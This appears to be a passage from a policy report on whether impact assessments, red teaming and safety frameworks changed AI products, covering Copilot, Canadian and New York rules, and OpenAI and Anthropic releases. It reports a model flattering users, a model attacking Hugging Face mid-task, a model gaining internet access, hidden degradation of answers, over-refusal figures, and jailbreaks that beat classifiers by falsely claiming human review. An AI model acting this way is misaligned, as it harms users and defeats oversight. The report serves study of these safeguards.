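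Microsoft added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their workplace messages. This is a clear design change, but the Dutch assessment probably did not cause it. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) credits discussions with works councils, the bodies that represent employees. The assessors also had reservations about the filter. Microsoft had described its purpose in only four sentences and gave customers no control over it, so it was unclear what the filter might wrongly remove from an answer.

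### How much the Dutch buyers achieved

The order of events makes it fairly clear that the assessment led to Microsoft's commitments. In December 2024, SLM reported that it had no concrete promises. Microsoft's later letter referred to the assessment by name and answered its concerns one by one. The effects also went beyond the Netherlands, since both Microsoft and SURF said that other customers would benefit from the improvements.

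However, the product changed less than the lower ratings suggest, because several of them apply only if institutions take precautions themselves. SURF told institutions to block Copilot's web searches, write policies on the use of generative AI and monitor the quality of work produced with it. It also asked them to pass on every complaint about inaccurate personal data. A risk can therefore fall from high to low partly because a university has promised to do more work. Privacy Company could not know when it made its assessment whether the university would do that work.

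In September 2025, SURF dropped its advice against using Copilot and recommended cautious, limited use instead. It planned to reassess Copilot after about six months and warned that it might raise the two medium risks to high if Microsoft did too little. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, reports that the next reassessment, in May 2026, left the recommendation unchanged. Both medium risks remained, and Microsoft was still keeping diagnostic data for up to 18 months.

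One explanation is that buyers have the most influence before they accept a product. Once SURF had accepted limited use, Microsoft had less to gain from shortening the retention period. But the two risks may also have been the hardest to reduce. Nobody knows how to stop a language model from making any false statements about people, and Microsoft says it needs the diagnostic data to keep its services secure and working. The record does not show which explanation matters more.

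Comparing these findings with the internal impact assessment that Microsoft's rules require for its AI systems could help show whether Microsoft overlooked the problems the Dutch assessors found or knew about them and considered them acceptable. If Microsoft overlooked them, the outside assessors contributed knowledge that a better internal form might also have provided. If it already knew, their main contribution was the threat of lost sales.

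### A human rights assessment that stopped early

SLM also began a broader assessment of Copilot, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which covers rights other than privacy, such as equal treatment. SLM was not obliged to do it, but wanted experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the form was poorly suited to a general-purpose system, and decided to look for other methods and ask the European Commission and Dutch regulators for guidance.

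A welfare office that buys software to detect fraud can describe who will be affected and what happens when the software is wrong. Copilot's uses are more varied, and someone might use it to draft an invitation and then to summarise complaints about an employee. An assessor can examine one of these uses at a time, but SLM was trying to advise the whole government about the product. The same problem will arise with any chatbot or general assistant when the form begins with the system's purpose, whoever requires it.

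The same problem could arise under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act requires public bodies and some companies, such as lenders and health insurers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. These organisations often did not build the systems they must assess. A bank or government office may therefore identify a harm that only its supplier can fix, and it will need some way to make the supplier fix it, as SURF and SLM had with Microsoft. According to SLM's memo, the act did not require such an assessment for Copilot.

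### Canada's compulsory assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal institutions to complete impact assessments since 2019. A department that wants to automate decisions fills in a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire on matters such as whether the system affects people's access to services, uses sensitive data or allows a human to intervene. The answers receive weighted scores, and the total determines an impact level from I to IV. Johnson and Heidari explain that this level determines which mitigations the department must adopt.

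In Canada, a high score on the impact assessment automatically brings further obligations. This avoids a weakness of Microsoft's 2022 form, which a team could complete without resolving the harms it listed. Every Canadian department must also test its data and model for accuracy and bias before putting a system into use, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). If the system is rated level II or above, the department must publish the assessment and an expert peer review before launch.

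The department answers the questions about its own system, though, so it has a reason to choose answers that keep the score low. Peer review and publication may discourage this, because a reviewer can question a suspicious answer, and so can a journalist or a lawyer once the assessment is public. But outsiders will struggle to challenge an optimistic answer if only the department knows how its staff will use the system.

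The published assessments also contain little information about design changes. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes one for a staffing pilot called Knockri and another for software that helps process applications from privately sponsored refugees. As with Google's celebrity service, a reader would need the earlier plans to know whether the questionnaire changed either system or whether the departments would have tested for bias and kept a human in charge anyway.

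Canada's public register of AI systems does not fill this gap. The Government of Canada, in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), called it an important step in building public trust. The register lists 409 systems at 42 institutions, but this is not a count of completed assessments, because it includes early projects and many tools that may not make decisions about anyone. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe the software's capabilities much better than they describe staff training, uncertainty or the judgement that employees must exercise. The researchers warn that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise", although they studied only its entries, not the systems themselves.

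A more useful register would list each system's impact level, the mitigations required at that level, and the system's design before and after the assessment. Researchers could then at least count how many systems changed and ask departments which changes they had already planned.

### What Canadian visa applicants experienced

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications by risk level, which influences how staff process them. The department published its impact assessment of the software along with a peer review by the National Research Council. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared both documents with applicants' experiences, as discussed on Reddit.

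The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but applicants had little idea how the department made its decisions. They compared their cases with those of strangers and tried to work out the rules. They also described waiting as a harm in its own right, because a delay can keep families apart or disrupt work and travel. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment did not adequately capture this.

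Reddit users are not representative, and worried applicants are probably more likely to post than those whose visas arrive on time. Few applicants can know whether the software, an officer or a missing document caused a delay. Still, the posts are good evidence that the form missed an important harm. In a case much like means-ends decoupling, the department had followed the procedure, paid attention to the listed risks and published the results, so an auditor checking compliance might have found nothing wrong.

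What a department counts as automation matters too. Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have also used a tool called Chinook, which summarizes complicated visa files. Lawyers complained that officers relied on these summaries and refused applications for generic reasons. The department replied that Chinook was based on Microsoft Excel, was not AI and did not make decisions. Even if that is true, a summary can influence a decision by leaving something out, so a rule that covers only automated decisions may miss software of this kind.

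### New York's law on hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must check the software every year for bias by race and gender, and the employer must publish the results and tell job applicants about the software. The audits are only partly anticipatory, because they continue after an employer starts using a tool, but they are a rare test of what happens when a law makes thousands of companies responsible for their own compliance.

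The main calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 35/50, or 0.70. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. Employers must publish the ratio but don't have to improve it. The law relies on embarrassment, applicants' complaints or the fear of a discrimination lawsuit to make them do so.

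For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). These low figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it covers their software. If only one in ten of the 391 used a covered tool, the 18 with audit reports would be almost half of those that needed one. If half used a covered tool, the figure would be about 9%. An outsider can't tell which is the case, because an employer that breaks the law and one with no covered tool both publish nothing.

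The number of published audits is a poor measure of whether hiring became fairer. If an employer commissions an audit, sees a bad result and stops using the tool, it has no audit to publish and looks the same in the count as an employer that ignored the law. The study would also count an employer as compliant if it published a poor result every year and changed nothing.

The city was better placed to investigate, but did so badly. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of companies. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem,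 according to AI Audits USA. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

Better enforcement would produce more audits but might not change the software. The law puts the main duties on employers, who often buy their hiring tools from a supplier. An employer with a bad result can complain to the supplier or switch to a competitor, but a single customer seldom has much influence over a product's design. Dutch universities got further with Microsoft because they negotiated through one organisation. New York's employers could also act together, for instance by agreeing not to buy tools whose impact ratios fall below a certain level, although they would need legal advice on whether competition law allows it.

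## Red teaming before release

In workshops and impact assessments, people predict what a product might do. Red teamers can show the product team an actual failure, with the prompt they used and the answer they got, which is harder to dismiss than a prediction. But red teamers start late, usually after the company has decided what the product is for and when it will launch.

### How a finding becomes a fix

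Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a repeated cycle of training and red teaming for Phi-3, a family of small language models. Staff chose which risks to address, such as hate speech, violence and help with phishing. They trained the models on examples of safe answers, ran standard tests and passed the best versions to a separate red team. The red teamers played two kinds of user, one who simply asks for harmful content and one who tries well-known tricks for getting past safeguards. After the red team reported what went wrong, other staff prepared new training examples to address those risks, retrained the models and returned them to the red team for further testing.

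After several rounds, Microsoft compared models with and without this safety training, using prompts from the red team. Those with the training gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average. This is a design change because retraining altered the models themselves.

It is less clear how much the red team contributed. Microsoft also used public safety data, which would probably have improved the models without any red teaming. The comparison may also overstate the improvement, because staff prepared training examples in response to the red team's reports and then measured progress on the red team's prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argue that the success rates of such attacks generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Microsoft avoided part of this problem by using the same prompts before and after, but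 the 75% does not estimate how much less harm people encountered in ordinary use.

Safety training can also make a model refuse reasonable requests. Microsoft measured this with a public test of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
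| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but also more than a quarter of the harmless ones. A team that retests only the harmful prompts would not notice the refusals of harmless ones. Llama 3's results suggest that developers can avoid many of these refusals.

Retesting is also difficult. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that a traditional security flaw is usually reproducible and easy to explain. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, its developers may not know why it gave a harmful answer, and people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. When Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias, it therefore sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures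 by hand. Even if a harmful answer never appears in 50 tries after a fix, the model could still be giving it about 6% of the time (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

### Testers under pressure

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. If testers find a serious problem at that stage, the company may have to rebuild software it thought was finished.

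Some managers responded by restraining the testers. One tester at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win", meaning the defenders, to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester's team, working on weather prediction software, found a way to pause the sensors linked to the AI system and generated fake reports of weather disasters. The flaw lay in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no means of repairing it. The leaders at first thought the fake reports might help promote the product on social media. Later they became furious and reacted to the working demonstration, which is supposed to be red teaming's great advantage, by ordering the team to stop its attacks.

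Other companies limited the tests in advance. One outside expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online. He wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat the terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the assigned words. A list makes it easy to count failures and specify a fix, but a chatbot can give a child bad advice without using any word on the list. Some of the fixes may also have served censorship more than users' safety.

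An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed "to be the second least" compliant because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. She said that being the safest would mean sacrificing customers' experience.

The testers were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending blue team, and in another project the red team was four part-time interns. Inexperienced people can find serious faults, but they are poorly placed to insist that senior colleagues fix them. Better tools may help a little. One tester produced test material much more easily once he began using ChatGPT to rewrite false stories in many versions. He said his red team eventually took the lead from the blue team in the exercises.

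Even experienced testers can miss problems if they know the defences too well. One interviewee said that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults in the same places. Another manager told testers to use their imagination because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. This encourages new ideas, but nobody then checks whether the engineers fixed the old attacks.

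In one case, testers found that an app for trying on clothes and makeup did not meet Apple's App Store standards. The finding put the developer under considerable pressure because Apple could keep the app out of its store, at a commercial cost to the developer.

These interviews are good evidence of how the cycle can break down, but not of how often it does. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers. The study also relies mostly on testers' accounts, and a manager might have stopped an exercise for a good reason that the tester did not know about.

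### What Microsoft reports about 100 products

Microsoft's red team is much better established than most of those in the Chinese study. The company set it up in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It employs specialists, consults outside experts in fields such as medicine, and tests how a product responds to ordinary users as well as attackers.

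Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, explain these methods in detail but report little about fixes. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the mitigations. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many faults the product teams fixed, postponed or accepted, so readers can't tell how many of the 100 products changed.

Only one of its five case studies describes a fix. An app that processed videos used an outdated software component, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. The other four studies covered a model that followed harmful instructions placed inside an image, a system for automating scams, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender stereotypes in generated pictures.

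The product teams may well have fixed some of those problems too, since the paper was written to advise other red teams rather than to record fixes. But it makes sense that the best-documented fix concerns outdated software, because engineers already knew how to repair that, while there is no standard repair for an image generator that keeps drawing bosses as men.

The paper contains no stories of managers telling testers to go easy on the defenders. This could be because Microsoft's red team has more independence, which is plausible given its size and history. It could also be because employees who publish under their company's name have much less freedom to describe a dispute than anonymous interviewees do.

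### Faults that government testers found

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their jobs and may know more about subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on a range of forbidden requests. They had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to the findings, and the testers tried again. The two teams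 met about once a week.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. For example, OpenAI closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave a product without triggering moderation. Because the cycle started two months before the first launch, some of these fixes almost certainly came before release, although OpenAI does not date them individually. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

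CAISI made its best-known finding from this work after ChatGPT Agent had launched, so the resulting fix doesn't count as a change before release. Its testers discovered two security flaws that, combined with an attack on the AI itself, could let someone take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report, which shows how quickly a company can act on a specific, repeatable failure.

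Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a more fundamental change. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that they could get a request past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this weakness. They also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking that one example. It says that testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, but it doesn't say when they found this jailbreak.

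These accounts strongly suggest that the tests caused design changes, because each fix corresponds to a particular fault. But both companies chose what to publish, and neither reported how often attacks succeeded before and after the fixes. The governments' announcements add little independent evidence. NIST (the US standards agency) and the AI Security Institute both welcomed the improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts.

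A later case shows why retesting matters. In 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every forbidden request OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

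The testing also depends on continued access. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's testers before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). American testers may find many of the faults AISI would, but a second team with different expertise would probably find others.

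### Filters, retraining and bigger changes

Most of the documented fixes changed a model's safeguards but not the product's purpose or main features. Suppose red teamers find that a homework app gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. The company could filter out replies that mention extreme diets, or retrain the model to respond more carefully. It could also remove open-ended chat so the app answers only homework questions, or offer the app only to teachers. All four are design changes, but the last two also prevent many problems the testers did not find.

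Filters and retraining are popular for good reasons. A company can add a filter shortly before launch and keep the features it wants to sell. For some risks, a filter may also be best for users. If a developer blocks a model's advice on biological weapons instead of cancelling the model, other people can still use the model.

The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that FAR.AI was concerned about how much the product relied on monitoring the agent as it reasoned and used other software. If an attacker defeated the monitoring, the other protections might not be enough.

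Red teaming may itself favour smaller fixes. When a red team reports that a prompt produces a harmful answer, the obvious response is to block that answer, not to ask whether the company should sell the product. An impact assessment at least covers the product's purpose. Testing of the Chinese weather software did raise a larger question, because the only adequate fix would have required rebuilding the system.

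Companies sometimes limit who can use a model. In June 2026, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). This was a much bigger restriction than a new filter, but OpenAI attributes it to a US government request and does not link it to a particular red-team finding.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days. The testers were experienced model designers, not a red team. They chatted with each new version to see how it behaved, which the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company gave other evidence more weight than the testers' doubts.

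The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

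Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against otherwise positive results, and it decided to launch the update.

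The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could affect many people.

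The decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. In a commentary, Interconnects estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and says that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". If testers are uneasy about 4 launches in 20 and only one of the four turns out badly, blocking all four would delay three good updates. But if each delay lasts a week, that seems acceptable to stop a bad update to a product with 500 million users.

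OpenAI could also have tested the vague impression before deciding whether to launch, for instance by giving the old and new versions 100 messages from people describing foolish plans and counting how often each version encouraged them. A large difference would have been much harder to overrule than a feeling. The test would have taken far less time than the later investigation and repair.

The company changed its review rules after the rollback:

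- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch.
- OpenAI committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.
- Reviewers must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
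- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The second rule directly addresses the mistake by making testers' doubts a formal part of the decision, but someone at OpenAI must still decide whether each doubt is serious enough. The episode is also poor evidence that the original checks worked. The testers had noticed something important, but this did not change what OpenAI shipped, and the withdrawal followed complaints and monitoring after release.

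### Is red teaming theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies and regulators often treat red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. They say this comes close to "security theater" (measures that reassure people without making them much safer). They base this on six public cases and a survey of 104 research papers. Five of the cases involved models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

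The exercises had little in common. Some experts worked for months, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, some testers kept returning to risks that were easy to demonstrate. Only half of the cases included published examples of the harmful behaviour. Developers often withheld details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes dealt with the risks properly.

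None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest this may be because internal teams have a conflict of interest and may never recommend withholding a model, while external teams often lack the power to block its release. This is a fair concern, but six cases can't show that red teaming never stops a release. The researchers found the cases by searching for public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly cancels a model is unlikely to publish a report on its testing.

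They also question which risks the tests cover. Most of the papers they surveyed examined content that people don't all agree is harmful, such as violent images, and fewer examined clear harms such as leaked private information. Efforts to suppress disputed content can make models overcautious. They cite a model that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

Feffer and colleagues see some value in red teaming, which in every case they studied revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private. They object mainly to the claims people make for red teaming, and they propose a list of questions for each exercise, including who is responsible for fixing the problems it finds and how anyone will know whether the fix worked.

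Later writers have responded to the criticism in different ways. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) supports the theatre interpretation, arguing that red teaming lets companies acknowledge public concern while showing that they are already dealing with it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defends the practice as one useful tool among others, but says current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and answer it with examples from their own work, though a count of completed fixes would have answered it better.

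The government tests of 2025 are probably the best reply so far to doubts about red teaming. Outside experts found specific faults, the developers changed their safeguards, and in OpenAI's case the testers tried again. That is clearly more than theatre, although the public has to rely largely on the companies' descriptions. By contrast, an exercise in which the boss wants the defenders to win is almost literally theatre. Both are called red teaming, so readers learn very little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a product unless they also know what happened next.

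*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) accepts several criticisms of current practice and proposes public red teaming by third parties. This would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when companies test their own models, and might reveal faults that their staff would miss or keep quiet about. But unless the testers also had some power over the launch, the developer could read their findings and release the model unchanged.

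## Tests tied in advance to a release decision

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states, before testing a model, what it will do about the results. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, chooses tests for it, and sets a threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards specified in the policy or hold the model back.

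OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

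### Why an early promise might work

Pressure to launch is strongest when a model is finished and a competitor has just released one. A rule that ties release to a test result is easier to agree on a year earlier, because nobody yet knows which product it will delay. If a model then fails a test named in a public framework, the people who want to launch it have to explain why the company should break its promise. OpenAI had set no required test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so uneasy testers had to make their case despite good scores.

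A release rule works only if everyone can tell when it applies, and that can depend as much on the burden of proof as on the threshold. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards if its model doubles novices' success rate at a risky laboratory task. In a trial, novices with the model succeed 1.8 times as often as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.5. This result neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. The company can therefore launch without the safeguards if the rule requires them only once it has shown a doubling, but not if the rule requires them until it has ruled one out.

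Many thresholds are much vaguer than this one. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers. Numerical thresholds are harder to dispute, but a benchmark score may not show what someone could do with the model. The word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's framework also leaves a lot to judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The company can also rewrite the framework.

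### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of protection for its models. Until May 2025, every model it released had the level 2 protections, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Level 3 adds defences against determined attackers. A model needs level 3 protections if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is far enough below one.

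When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model did not need level 3 safeguards but warned that near-future models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began preparing those safeguards. It released its next large model, Claude Opus 4, with them. The main change to the product was a set of classifiers that scan users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also began paying outsiders to find ways past the classifiers.

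Other changes protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. For example, copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second (both figures are invented) would take more than 11 days.

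Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these measures. It called the decision a precaution, although under its own rule the uncertainty seems to have been reason enough. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same month, cites a *TIME* report that evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons.

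Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4, and Sonnet 4 kept the level 2 protections, according to the system card for the two models. Because the two models were released together and faced the same competitors, the extra safeguards on Opus 4 probably resulted from Anthropic's assessment of what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic might have added some filter for weapons without any policy, but the policy helps explain why a whole set of protections was ready on launch day.

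This is one of the best-documented cases of an anticipatory exercise changing a product, because Anthropic's warning came before the launch and the safeguards match the danger it named. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The change was also narrow, since the safeguards addressed only harms related to these weapons. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

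### One model in two forms

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It does the same with some requests that could help someone copy its abilities into another model. These safeguards take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's announcement, and sometimes catch harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had run safety evaluations and red teaming and had let outsiders attack Fable 5 before release.

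Because the two products share the same underlying model, comparing them shows exactly what Anthropic changed, but not what it would have done without the tests. It might have released the full model to everyone, in which case the tests prevented a serious risk, or kept it within the small group, in which case the safeguards made a wider release possible. Anthropic wrote that it had set the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", which suggests that the safeguards served both purposes.

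Complaints from users led to at least one later change. Fable 5 originally gave worse answers to some requests about machine learning research without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and other users were also angry. Anthropic quickly revised the restriction so that the model refuses such requests or passes them on, and tells the user either way. Pre-release tests had not prevented this mistake, perhaps because they were designed to find dangerous answers, not unfair treatment of customers.

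### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times in 2026. Some of these decisions followed incidents, but the most relevant one followed a test.

| Date | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 August | One of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task | Paused some work in which models could run code or use the internet, then isolated it more strictly |
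| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 1–3 September | More tests showed that Astra had reached the threshold | Limited access to its strongest hacking tools and released it with stronger safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

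The first and last decisions are poor evidence for anticipatory exercises because OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong. In the first case, the victim was another company. The changes may still be valuable. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The system added about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that had foreseen the attack could have introduced this monitoring earlier.

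Astra is a better example of a framework changing what a developer did. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and noted that the model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The framework required safeguards during development at that level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work for this reason. As with Opus 4, the company acted before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. Later tests justified the caution, and OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

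It is less clear that OpenAI would have been so strict without the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gave both the attack and the test result as reasons for urgent work on the company's safeguards. The attack had shown that a model could cause real damage during development, which made the test result much harder to dismiss. A framework may have more influence in the weeks after an accident than at other times.

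The delay was also short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections against harmful cyber actions at release as significantly stronger. The short delay is not necessarily a failure, since the framework calls for adequate safeguards rather than a long wait. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

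The two cases suggest why forecasts are useful. Anthropic expected to need level 3 safeguards and started building them before it had a model that might require them, so they were ready at launch. OpenAI had to pause work on Astra while it moved that work to more secure systems. A developer that acts on a forecast may build protection it doesn't need, but one that waits for the test result may have to either stop or break its own rule.

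### Safety cases and staged reviews

A test before release comes too late to prevent accidents during training. In September 2026, while its most capable models were still paused, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

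A safety case fails if one of its essential claims is false, whereas a team can often complete an impact assessment with harms unresolved. For example, a developer might claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and might cite the design of the network and a record of failed attempts to escape from it. A reviewer who found an open connection would have a specific reason to stop the run. OpenAI's September incident involved this kind of problem.

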